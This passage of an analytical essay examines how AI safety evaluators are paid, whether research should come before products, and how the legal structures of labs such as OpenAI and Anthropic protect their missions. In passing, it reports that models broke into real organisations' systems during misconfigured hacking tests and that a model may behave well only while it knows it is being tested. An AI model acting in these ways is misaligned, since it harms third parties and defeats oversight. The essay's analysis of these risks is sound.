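Outside investigations are also limited by time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total. METR took no payment for that work. The team had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator described their results as often wrong or overconfident. The longer pilots of November should allow more careful work.

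The four assessments that OpenAI has arranged evaluate models, tests and monitors. As thezvi observes, none is designed to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An auditor under a law such as Illinois's would have to examine the company's conduct, which gives the company more reason to care who the auditor is.

### How a fee can change a report

A tester does not have to be corrupt for payment to matter. It can choose an easier test, describe a failure mildly, or accept the developer's explanation of a strange result. The incentive depends on four quantities. Let *V* be the profit the tester expects from the client in future years, and *p* the extra chance of losing that client after a harsh report. Let *L* be what the tester would lose if somebody exposed a softened report, and *q* the chance of exposure. Softening the report pays if

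*pV* > *qL*

Suppose a client's future work is worth $1.5 million to a tester, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points. An honest report then costs the tester $600,000 on average. If being caught softening the report would cost the tester $5 million and has a 5% chance of happening, softening costs $250,000 on average, so the tester makes more money by softening. If the chance of being caught is 15%, softening costs $750,000 on average, and honesty is the better business decision.

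Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research refuses payment that depends on a test's outcome, refuses other grants and investments from companies it tests, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. It still generally asks the tested company to pay a fair market price, because it thinks a healthy testing industry needs paying customers. The rules reduce *V* by excluding gifts and shares, but they don't remove the hope of another contract.

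METR refuses company money, so *V* includes no fee. But a tester that takes no fee can still lose its access, and a group that exists to study frontier models may value access more than money.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has run a controlled experiment on who pays for AI tests. The best evidence comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed how auditors were assigned and paid. Gujarat already required many factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

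The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. For the selected factories, they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to some factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
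- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

Independent teams also took measurements at factories under the old system. They found that 59% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while auditors had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came largely from the incentives rather than the auditors' skill or character.

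The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is moderate compared with the differences among factories. The worst polluters cut most. Factories that expected an honest reading presumably had more to fear from the regulator, which could close them.

In the formula, random assignment cut *p* almost to zero, because a factory could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. The repeated measurements raised *q*. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show precisely how much each contributed. Pooling the money might achieve much less if the tested company still chose the tester.

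A similar pool would be easy to set up for AI. If five developers each contributed $2 million a year, it could buy 11 evaluations a year at $900,000 each. An independent body could choose the testers and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. The formula applies to AI testers as much as to pollution auditors, which is probably the most useful lesson from Gujarat.

Other features would be harder to copy. Pollution has a unit and a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney again, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is deceptive. Two honest testers could therefore reach different conclusions, and a check could penalise testers for good judgement as well as for dishonesty. A factory's managers may also clean up before an inspection, but a model that recognises a test can behave well during it even if nobody at the company intends to cheat.

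Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. AI has only a few frontier developers, and its testers have different skills, so a purely random draw might send biologists to examine a computer-security problem. A body could draw at random from a short list of qualified testers, but if the list had only two names, a developer would soon learn what to expect from each. Developers would also resist giving secrets to a tester they had not chosen.

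Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator with enforcement powers, but under the White House accord, a developer that receives a bad report faces no legal penalty for continuing as before. Paying testers in a better way should make reports on AI more truthful too, but whether developers then behave more safely depends on who can act on those reports.

### When a test causes damage

An independent tester can still make serious mistakes. Irregular, a company that has worked with leading developers, tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. The model normally receives an imitation network and instructions to break into it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, and Irregular was the contractor involved.

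These incidents are evidence about the competence of both companies. The developer supplied powerful models and the contractor specialised in this kind of testing, yet their arrangements failed to keep the models away from real targets. A contractor's final report is unlikely to reveal such a fault, so a buyer or regulator needs to inspect the test environment before the test begins and know which company is responsible for watching the model while it runs.

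The incidents also show that testing can harm people who never agreed to take part. A contract can divide the costs between developer and tester, but it does not stop a harmed organisation from suing either of them. A claim for $10 million would bankrupt a group with a yearly budget of $4 million unless it had insurance or the developer had promised to cover the damage. Such a promise would give the group another financial reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

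## When should foundational research come before products?

Testing companies, like software companies, are paid to work on problems their customers already have. Foundational alignment research often concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet. An organisation that starts with this research needs donors or patient investors for years before it has anything to sell. One that starts with a product can earn money sooner, but its customers will influence which questions it studies. Experienced people disagree about which should come first, largely because they disagree about how much they can learn from present-day AI and how soon far more capable systems will arrive.

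### The case for starting with research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, argued for theory long before language models existed. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrated the argument in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no theory of gravity. Most people expect to reach the Moon by building better rockets and steering on the way. A few mathematicians are instead trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Nobody plans to fire one, but people who cannot work out how to do it do not understand enough to aim at the Moon.

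The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a more specific reason. It expects modern training methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. A bank's complaints about its assistant cover only the mistakes the assistant makes today, and the bank won't pay to fix a fault that appears only in a much larger model.

Theory may also need many years of consecutive work. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued in 2022 that some alignment research has to happen in sequence, so adding people does not speed it up much. If a problem has five steps that each take a year and depend on the one before, 50 researchers will need five years, the same as five would. A company that interrupts the work for a product launch cannot make up the time later by hiring.

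Conjecture's founders made a more commercial argument in their 2022 question session. They said they did no conceptual research with a product in mind. Their researchers would follow whatever looked most promising, and the founders expected good enough research to produce useful by-products. They thought finding something to sell would be the easy part, but Conjecture's later history suggests they were wrong.

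The anonymous critics who assessed Conjecture in 2023 were more worried about its growth. New companies are usually told to stay small until they have a product people want, and the critics thought an alignment group should likewise stay small until it has a promising research direction. Conjecture instead hired quickly, partly to try more ideas. A small team that loses faith in an idea can switch to another within a day, but a larger organisation has managers to consult and staff it hired for the old project, some of whom will defend it. The critics expected growth to be even riskier in alignment than in software, because it takes much longer to discover that research is leading nowhere than that nobody wants a product.

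This is a good argument for finding a direction before hiring, but not for theory in particular, because a large theory group without a good idea would have the same trouble.

### The case for starting with customers

BlueDot argues in its essay on start-ups that research groups have bad incentives of their own, such as publishing at prestigious conferences, pleasing grantmakers and building empires. They can also fail without anyone noticing when nobody uses their research, whereas a start-up that fails runs out of money, and other founders can learn from it. BlueDot still wants some non-profits to make longer-term bets, so its disagreement with MIRI is partly about how many people should do each kind of work.

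AE Studio's staff expect that a solution to alignment may combine many partial solutions rather than rely on one great insight. They think experienced researchers have spent too much effort explaining why early ideas will fail and too little developing them. Customers give founders a reason to keep going. But the staff admit that having customers also makes a company's link to its real goal less direct, because the company learns what people believe about safety, which may not be true.

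A related argument is that present models are the best evidence anyone has. BlueDot doubts that researchers who never see AI in everyday use can identify the details that matter. Some theory is hard to connect to real systems. ARC became known for a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model report what it knows. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), explains it with a model that predicts what a bank's security camera will show. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict a normal picture even though it has registered the burglary. The visitor found the problem philosophically sensible but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

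However, an organisation can study current models without selling anything. METR and some theory groups do so on donations. The argument is therefore much stronger for doing experiments early than for starting a company.

Short timelines may be the most serious objection to slow theoretical research. BlueDot finds it plausible that AI will transform society in less than a decade, and says that having a safety product six months earlier could matter a great deal. A researcher who studies the basic theory of reasoning and goals writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. The researcher believes the same of most AI safety work, and so gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race. MIRI had already put policy and public communication ahead of research in January 2024, because it thought alignment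 research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

So people with short timelines may decide that neither theory nor products will be ready soon enough, and campaign for more time instead.

A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. The chance that a research programme helps is

*P* = *P*(enough time) × *P*(the result works on much more capable AI)

Suppose a theory programme needs eight years, and there is a 40% chance of having that long and a 20% chance that the theory then works. The programme has an 8% chance of helping. A method that a company develops with its customers might need only two years, with a 90% chance of having enough time but only a 5% chance of working on far more capable systems. Its overall chance is 4.5%, so the theory programme looks better. If the chance of having eight years falls to 20%, the theory programme's chance drops to 4%, slightly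 below that of the company's method.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. But two people who agree about timelines can still disagree about whether foundational research should come before products if only one of them thinks methods developed on current models will keep working on later ones.

### How research-first groups have done

Conjecture planned to spend its first months on foundational research. *A Retrospective after 8 Months of Work* (2022) describes what its researchers produced before it put more effort into products. Its interpretability team proposed polytopes (regions of a network's activations) as a new basic unit for describing neural networks, but could not say how anyone would use them to interpret a model. An essay describing language models as simulators was popular, but experienced alignment researchers did not find it helpful. Conjecture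 thought it had spent too long on both. After it switched to short experiments, its interpretability team learned more in two months than in the previous six.

Eight months is too short to judge foundational research, so these results are little evidence of whether years of theory would have succeeded. They do suggest that research-first groups benefit from testing their ideas quickly, even when they have no customers.

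Conjecture also tried to produce new theorists through its incubator, Refine, which hosted five people from August to October 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Conjecture hoped each would develop a research agenda radically different from existing ones. Its *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five did. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

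The participants wrote about 25 posts, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Adam Shimi, who ran it, blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in alignment already used, so he was not going to find linguists or sociologists. He also came to doubt the goal, because training people to find new directions leaves them the hard question of how to solve alignment. He did not plan another round.

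A commenter who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought his verdict was too harsh, since very few people find a truly new direction even when everything goes well. If one participant in 20 succeeds on average, a group of five would produce no successes 77% of the time. Refine's result is therefore weak evidence against incubators, though it shows that three months is very little time to develop a new theory.

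ARC has worked on theory for much longer. It has moved from eliciting latent knowledge towards what it calls the matching sampling principle. Developers usually estimate how a model behaves by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting the results. ARC wants to calculate the answer from the network's weights, at least as accurately as sampling does and without using more computing power.

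For example, suppose a single artificial neuron replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve. A formula gives its exact average output, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without any sampling. Someone who estimates the average from 100 sampled inputs will typically be wrong by about 0.06, and reducing the error to 0.006 takes 10,000 inputs.

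Research into calculating a model's behaviour from its weights could matter for safety when faults are rare. If a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million, a developer who tests 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of seeing it. A good enough calculation might reveal the danger without the developer having to find such an input.

Real models have billions of connected neurons, so no simple formula exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has found fairly general methods that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems, and in 2026 it was running a public contest to improve its estimates for simple networks with random weights. A researcher who first worked there as an intern in 2022 says ARC made faster theoretical progress in 2025 than in any earlier year, though this is an insider's opinion. Networks with random weights are also very different from trained language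 models. No customer would have paid for this work, as one would expect of foundational research whether or not it eventually succeeds.

Timaeus, another theory group, attracted much more money as it connected its mathematics to real models. It works on singular learning theory, which relates what a network has learned to how its errors change when its weights change. According to *Timaeus in 2024*, it started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. Its listed successes included confirming parts of the theory and applying the resulting techniques to models with billions of parameters. These are the group's own judgements of how well the theory describes networks, not of whether it makes them safer.

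In 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, first called Sequent. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 461* that they started it because they believed alignment was "not on track". Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution includes a base amount of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. At the hypothetical organisation's cost of $267,000 per person, 60 staff would cost $16 million a year, and the base amount would last more than six years. Resolution will probably spend much more on computing, so the money may run out a good deal sooner.

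The grant frees Resolution from needing customers, but the 2023 critics' warning about fast growth still applies to it. Its founders have far more research experience than Conjecture's had, and it plans several lines of research, so one failed idea should do less damage. It depends on a single donor for now, but hopes to raise larger sums from a mix of sources after it has shown some success.

Most theorists still work on a smaller scale. Vanessa Kosoy's project CoRAL, which studies the mathematics of learning agents, has funding until about the end of 2027, according to *ALTER Israel 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project's first 60 grants. Theory is easier to fund than when Conjecture started, but a theorist with an unusual idea and no track record may still wait a long time for funding.

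### What automated researchers make cheaper

AI systems can now do some alignment research themselves, which could change the order in which an organisation should do research and build products. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults, including deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

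Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared the result. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public tests of the fault. For each test it calculated

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline here is the original model's score and 1 is perfect, so a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.33. This discouraged the agents from fixing one version of a fault and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that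 clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers, each given up to eight hours, proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not improve their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts per fault. With so many attempts, the best score was probably also a little lucky. Chen and colleagues say that this was not a direct comparison. They also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point.

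The cost difference is large even if the humans would have done better with more attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 plus processor rental, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in showing they are useful, but the researchers have published their code and tests, so others can check the main experiments.

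The study shows that automation makes research much cheaper when the goal is to reduce a known fault that a test can already measure. Customers are also most willing to buy this kind of research. If a start-up sells a method for reducing sycophancy, its customers may soon be able to get an agent to develop one for about $1,000. Good tests should become more valuable, because agents need them to measure whether a method works. Chen and colleagues propose that humans choose or build the tests and refine the methods that agents find.

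Foundational research is harder to automate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably tell whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but deciding whether it is relevant to a future AI system is fuzzy, and people can make systematic errors when judging such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists took decades to abandon the idea. They could correct that mistake safely, but a developer that wrongly believes a powerful AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

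AI agents could make this worse. Developers train them partly on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots. If three safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. That rises to once in ten if they all have the same weakness. Many AI-written papers could therefore make people more confident without adding much evidence.

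Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, leads Resolution, which intends to automate part of its theory and experiments. This plan is compatible with the paper if Resolution uses agents for proofs and code and its researchers make the fuzzy judgements themselves. Even this partial automation could help if timelines are short. In the earlier calculation, if agents cut the theory programme from eight years to four and the chance of having enough time doubled from 20% to 40%, the programme's chance of helping would return to 8%. Resolution's agent-foundations researchers joined partly to try such automation, though the one who announced the move is unsure how much AI will help.

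Automation strengthens the case for paying people to do foundational research, since AI agents can increasingly do the work that is easier to sell. It also lets theorists test some ideas within days for very little money, so they have less reason to wait for customers' feedback.

### Funding one goal for a fixed term

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a possible middle way. It is a full-time team, usually a non-profit, funded to reach one technical goal within a fixed term, often about five years. It hires engineers and managers as a start-up would, but it produces a tool, dataset or method for anyone to use. Convergent Research, an American non-profit founded in 2021, sets up FROs in several sciences. One of them, the Lean FRO, began in 2023 with a five-year plan to improve Lean, a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs that computers can check.

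Running the hypothetical 15-person organisation for five years would cost $20 million. Its researchers would not have to look for customers or apply for a new grant every year, so they could do the long, uninterrupted work that Soares described. The fixed term also partly addresses BlueDot's complaint that research groups can survive for years by persuading donors. When the term ends, the team will have either reached its goal or not. It can then close, hand its tool to another non-profit, or start a company if customers want what it built.

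The goal has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. ARC's research might one day supply one, such as estimating how often a trained billion-parameter model makes a certain rare mistake more accurately than sampling can with the same amount of compute. A funder could set an earlier test, perhaps on a much smaller model after two years, and stop paying if the team failed it. A group still looking for the right definitions could not honestly promise anything so precise. If a funder demanded a milestone anyway, the researchers would have a reason to choose a question they could finish over a more important one.

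## Which legal forms and voting rights protect the research mission?

A focused research organisation that wants to sell what it has built must first decide who will own the new company, and any alignment organisation that takes investors' money faces a similar decision. The organisation's legal form determines who can end the research when other work pays better, and whether anyone can sue to stop them. Founders have invented some elaborate protections, but in the hardest tests so far, control over money and staff has mattered at least as much as voting rights.

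### Six legal forms

The table gives the usual position in the United States. Details vary by state, and founders can change many of them by contract.

| Form | Who controls it | Who may receive profits | What money it can raise | Who can enforce the mission in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | A board, which usually chooses its own successors | Nobody | Donations, grants, fees, loans | The state attorney general; sometimes its own directors |
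| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor's board, which usually leaves daily decisions to the project's leaders | Nobody | Donations, grants and fees, through the sponsor | The attorney general, who oversees the sponsor |
| Charity that owns a company | The charity's board, while the charity holds most of the votes | The charity and any other shareholders | Donations for the charity, investment for the company | The attorney general, through the charity |
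| Ordinary company under founder control | The founders | Shareholders | Investment, loans, sales | Usually nobody |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Shareholders | Investment, loans, sales | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Company with a trust that elects directors | The trustees, through the directors they choose | Shareholders | Investment, loans, sales | Whoever the trust agreement names; shareholders too if the company is a PBC |

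A charity can sell software or tests and pay good salaries. But it cannot sell shares or pay out profits, so nobody can get rich by closing its research.

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that legally houses a project so that the project can receive donations. It handles payroll and accounts, usually for a percentage of the project's income. At 7%, the hypothetical organisation with a $4 million budget would pay $280,000 a year. The sponsor's board makes the final decisions because the sponsor is legally responsible for the money.

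The public benefit corporation, the form Elicit and Goodfire chose, is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose, so a hospital harmed by an unsafe AI system could not sue on this ground. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Courts will also normally accept a decision if the directors were well informed, had no personal stake in it and did not choose something that no sensible person would. Directors can therefore legally close a research programme after considering its value to the public purpose. Shareholders can also vote to remove that purpose if the board proposes it.

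In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) makes much difference. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Start-up investors also seldom sue, because suing would damage their reputation. If somebody needs the power to hold directors to the mission, the company can grant them a veto by contract. For example, a charity that spun out a product could keep one share with a veto over any cut to the new company's research budget. If Weiss is right, the extra rules an organisation writes for itself matter more than whether it is a PBC.

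### Apollo Research and Luthien

Apollo Research wrote some extra rules when it became a PBC in January 2026. Until then it had worked under a fiscal sponsor, but it had said publicly in 2023 that it might become a company, and it had also told its foundation funders.

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation (PBC) partly because demand for its tests was growing. It also thought that safety research and tools were so far behind the risks of frontier AI that only much larger organisations could catch up, and that a PBC could grow more easily. Finally, it expected frontier safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

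Apollo planned to expand its research as well as set up the separate product team. That team would first serve companies that build or use the most advanced agents, and later adapt its tools for other customers.

To protect the mission as the company grows, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for what it calls mission directors. They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a mandate to put the mission before other considerations, whereas an ordinary PBC director has to balance the mission against those considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, and the first mission director was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress.

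Mission directors cannot outvote the others. On a board of three, Kokotajlo has the deciding vote only when the other two disagree. If the board grows to five, he will have one vote in five. If it grows to six, there will be two mission directors, who will need one other director's vote to block a proposal and two to pass one.

A mission director can still be useful without a majority on the board. Directors see the company's accounts and plans, and one who resigned publicly because the others had abandoned the research could badly embarrass a company that sells safety. The protection depends largely on who can appoint and dismiss mission directors, which Apollo did not specify in its announcement. If ordinary shareholders can dismiss them, those shareholders can end the protection whenever they choose.

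Apollo had developed intellectual property as a non-profit, and charities generally cannot give their assets away to private owners. Apollo therefore hired an outside firm to value what the new company needed, and the company paid the non-profit that amount.

A non-profit that sells a tool to a company at a fair price can still miss out on most of the tool's later value. Suppose donors spent $3 million on developing the tool, and a valuer puts it at $500,000 because nobody has bought it yet. If the tool later makes the company worth $100 million, the non-profit still has only its $500,000, unless it took part of the price in shares.

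In January, Apollo had not decided exactly what would happen to the non-profit, but it intended to spend the remaining funds on the original mission, for example by supporting research on scheming and policy work on loss of control. It was also still working on further rules for the company, so the mission seats may not be the final design.

Luthien, a much smaller group with a product for coding agents, soon followed and cited Apollo as a model. It had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme in San Francisco that ran from January to April 2026 and required a for-profit company. Luthien's founders also thought grants came too slowly for a market in which coding agents were spreading fast. The non-profit was still waiting for approval of its tax-deductible status. Luthien dealt with its earlier donors case by case. The new company had no intellectual property to buy, because the founders had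 assigned theirs directly to it.

Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a mission director, but the founders have postponed the appointment and set no deadline. Until a director is elected, the mission depends on pledges that both founders have signed and on their shares, which carry seven votes each. The delay is understandable in such a small company, but it means the founders will have to set up their own overseer later, when they may have investors who would prefer that the company not have one.

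### How founders keep control

Conjecture relied on founder control alone. Its founders held a large majority of the voting shares and told investors they hoped to keep that majority indefinitely, even if the company went public. Leahy had the only seat on the board. If the board grew, he would have three votes, so it would take four other directors with one vote each to outvote him.

Founders can apply the same idea to shares. Suppose they own a fraction *f* of all the shares, and each of their shares carries three votes while everyone else's carries one. They keep a majority while

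3*f* > 1 − *f*

which means that *f* must be more than a quarter. With *k* votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so Luthien's founders need just over an eighth.

The next table shows how long this lasts if the founders start with all the shares and each funding round gives new investors 20% of the company. The founders own 80% after one round and 64% after two.

| Votes per founder share | Founders need more than | Round in which they lose their majority |
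|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of shares | 4th |
| 3 | 25% | 7th |
| 7 | 12.5% | 10th |

Extra votes protect whatever the founders decide, which may not be the research that staff joined to do or donors meant to fund. Investors never took control of Conjecture, yet the company dropped its interpretability agenda within a year because its leaders preferred another. The change may have been good scientific judgement, but the researchers who had joined to do interpretability had no vote to stop it. Controlling every vote also could not make anyone invest more money.

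In 2023, anonymous critics recommended that Conjecture adopt "springing governance". The founders would keep their votes until a set trigger, such as a certain valuation or signs that very powerful AI was close. The votes would then pass to a board of outside advisers, while the founders and investors kept their financial stakes.

This seems well suited to alignment start-ups, because founders most need freedom while the company is small, and their mistakes affect other people more as it grows. Choosing the trigger is the hard part. A valuation is easy to check but can be irrelevant. Conjecture's investors had paid about $10 million for roughly a third of the company, valuing it at about $30 million, so a trigger at $1 billion would never have taken effect. Signs of very powerful AI are more relevant, but experts would argue about them, and founders who wanted to keep their votes could deny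 seeing any. The rules would also have to stop the founders from deleting the clause just before the trigger, perhaps by requiring the outside board's consent to any change.

### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI started with a stronger structure than any of these small companies and changed it twice to raise more money. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose supporters pledged $1 billion. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company, which the non-profit's board fully controlled, to raise billions for computing and staff. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and later rounds reportedly had lower caps. The non-profit would get everything above the caps.

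Weiss doubts that caps on financial returns restrain investors much. A large technology company that invests in an AI developer often wants early access to the developer's models or a new market for its own services, and a cap limits neither.

A cap on returns can even make investors less patient. Suppose an investor's return is capped at $200 million and the stake is worth that much today. If the company delays a product to make it safer, the stake is equally likely to rise to $500 million or fall to $50 million. Without the cap, waiting is worth $275 million on average, so the investor should support the delay. With the cap, waiting is worth only $125 million on average, because the investor cannot keep more than $200 million if the stake rises.

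The main test of the board's control came in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors lost their seats. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff. Weiss calls this kind of pressure informal control, and expects even directors who fully share the public's interests to give way if the company would otherwise fail.

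In 2024 investors made a $6.6 billion funding round conditional on OpenAI adopting a more conventional structure and removing the profit cap within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold shares but no longer have full control. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the non-profit in control.

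OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). It can also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained about 20 commitments, including these:

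- On safety and security questions, the company must put the mission before profit.
- The Foundation holds special shares that let it appoint and dismiss the company's directors.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model.
- The attorneys general can meet the Foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

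Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the first plan, thought the result was much better than the December 2024 proposal, but that the public had lost a great deal compared with what OpenAI promised in 2015. Under the old structure, the non-profit would have received all profits above the caps, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. Now shareholders other than the non-profit own 74% of the company, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032.

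Whitmer also worried about whether the committee would use its power. In November 2025 it had four part-time members and no staff of its own, and its members would need considerable courage to block a product worth billions of dollars. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The attorneys general required the Foundation to add one more director who is not on the company's board.

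The attorneys general may be the strongest part of the arrangement, because they can go to court and do not need OpenAI's money. California has since sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, so its attorney general is willing to confront it. Most small PBCs have no such agreement. An alignment organisation that starts as a charity falls under an attorney general's supervision, but gives up much of that protection when its work moves into a separate company.

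### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and that number grew over time to a majority.

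That majority was not always secure. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that in October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left the trust's three directors and three others, including Dario Amodei, who could break ties as chief executive. Until the trust filled the vacant seat, the other three could prevail in a tied vote.

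Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such provision in the company's charter and presumes it is in the unpublished trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque. Outsiders cannot judge how safe the trust is without knowing how many votes it takes to remove it.

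Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company now has five classes of shares, described in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and offered only Class A to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
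|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |

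The listing greatly strengthened the founders' position. Their 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic issues more Class A shares, unlike the founders' majority in the earlier example. It also lets them elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Before the listing, one group of investors elected one of those three. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide most shareholder votes.

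The trust can restrain the founders only indirectly, through the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, a trust that opposed the founders would need enough employees on its side. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive.

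The two groups also have different financial interests. The trustees do not gain from a higher share price. Each founder had more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their incentive to raise the share price, but each would still keep about $4 billion.

Founder control will end after most of the founders leave. If fewer than three remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. This resembles springing governance, but is triggered by the founders' departure. The trust should then have much more power, and thezvi expects it to run the company, though he considers it a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety.

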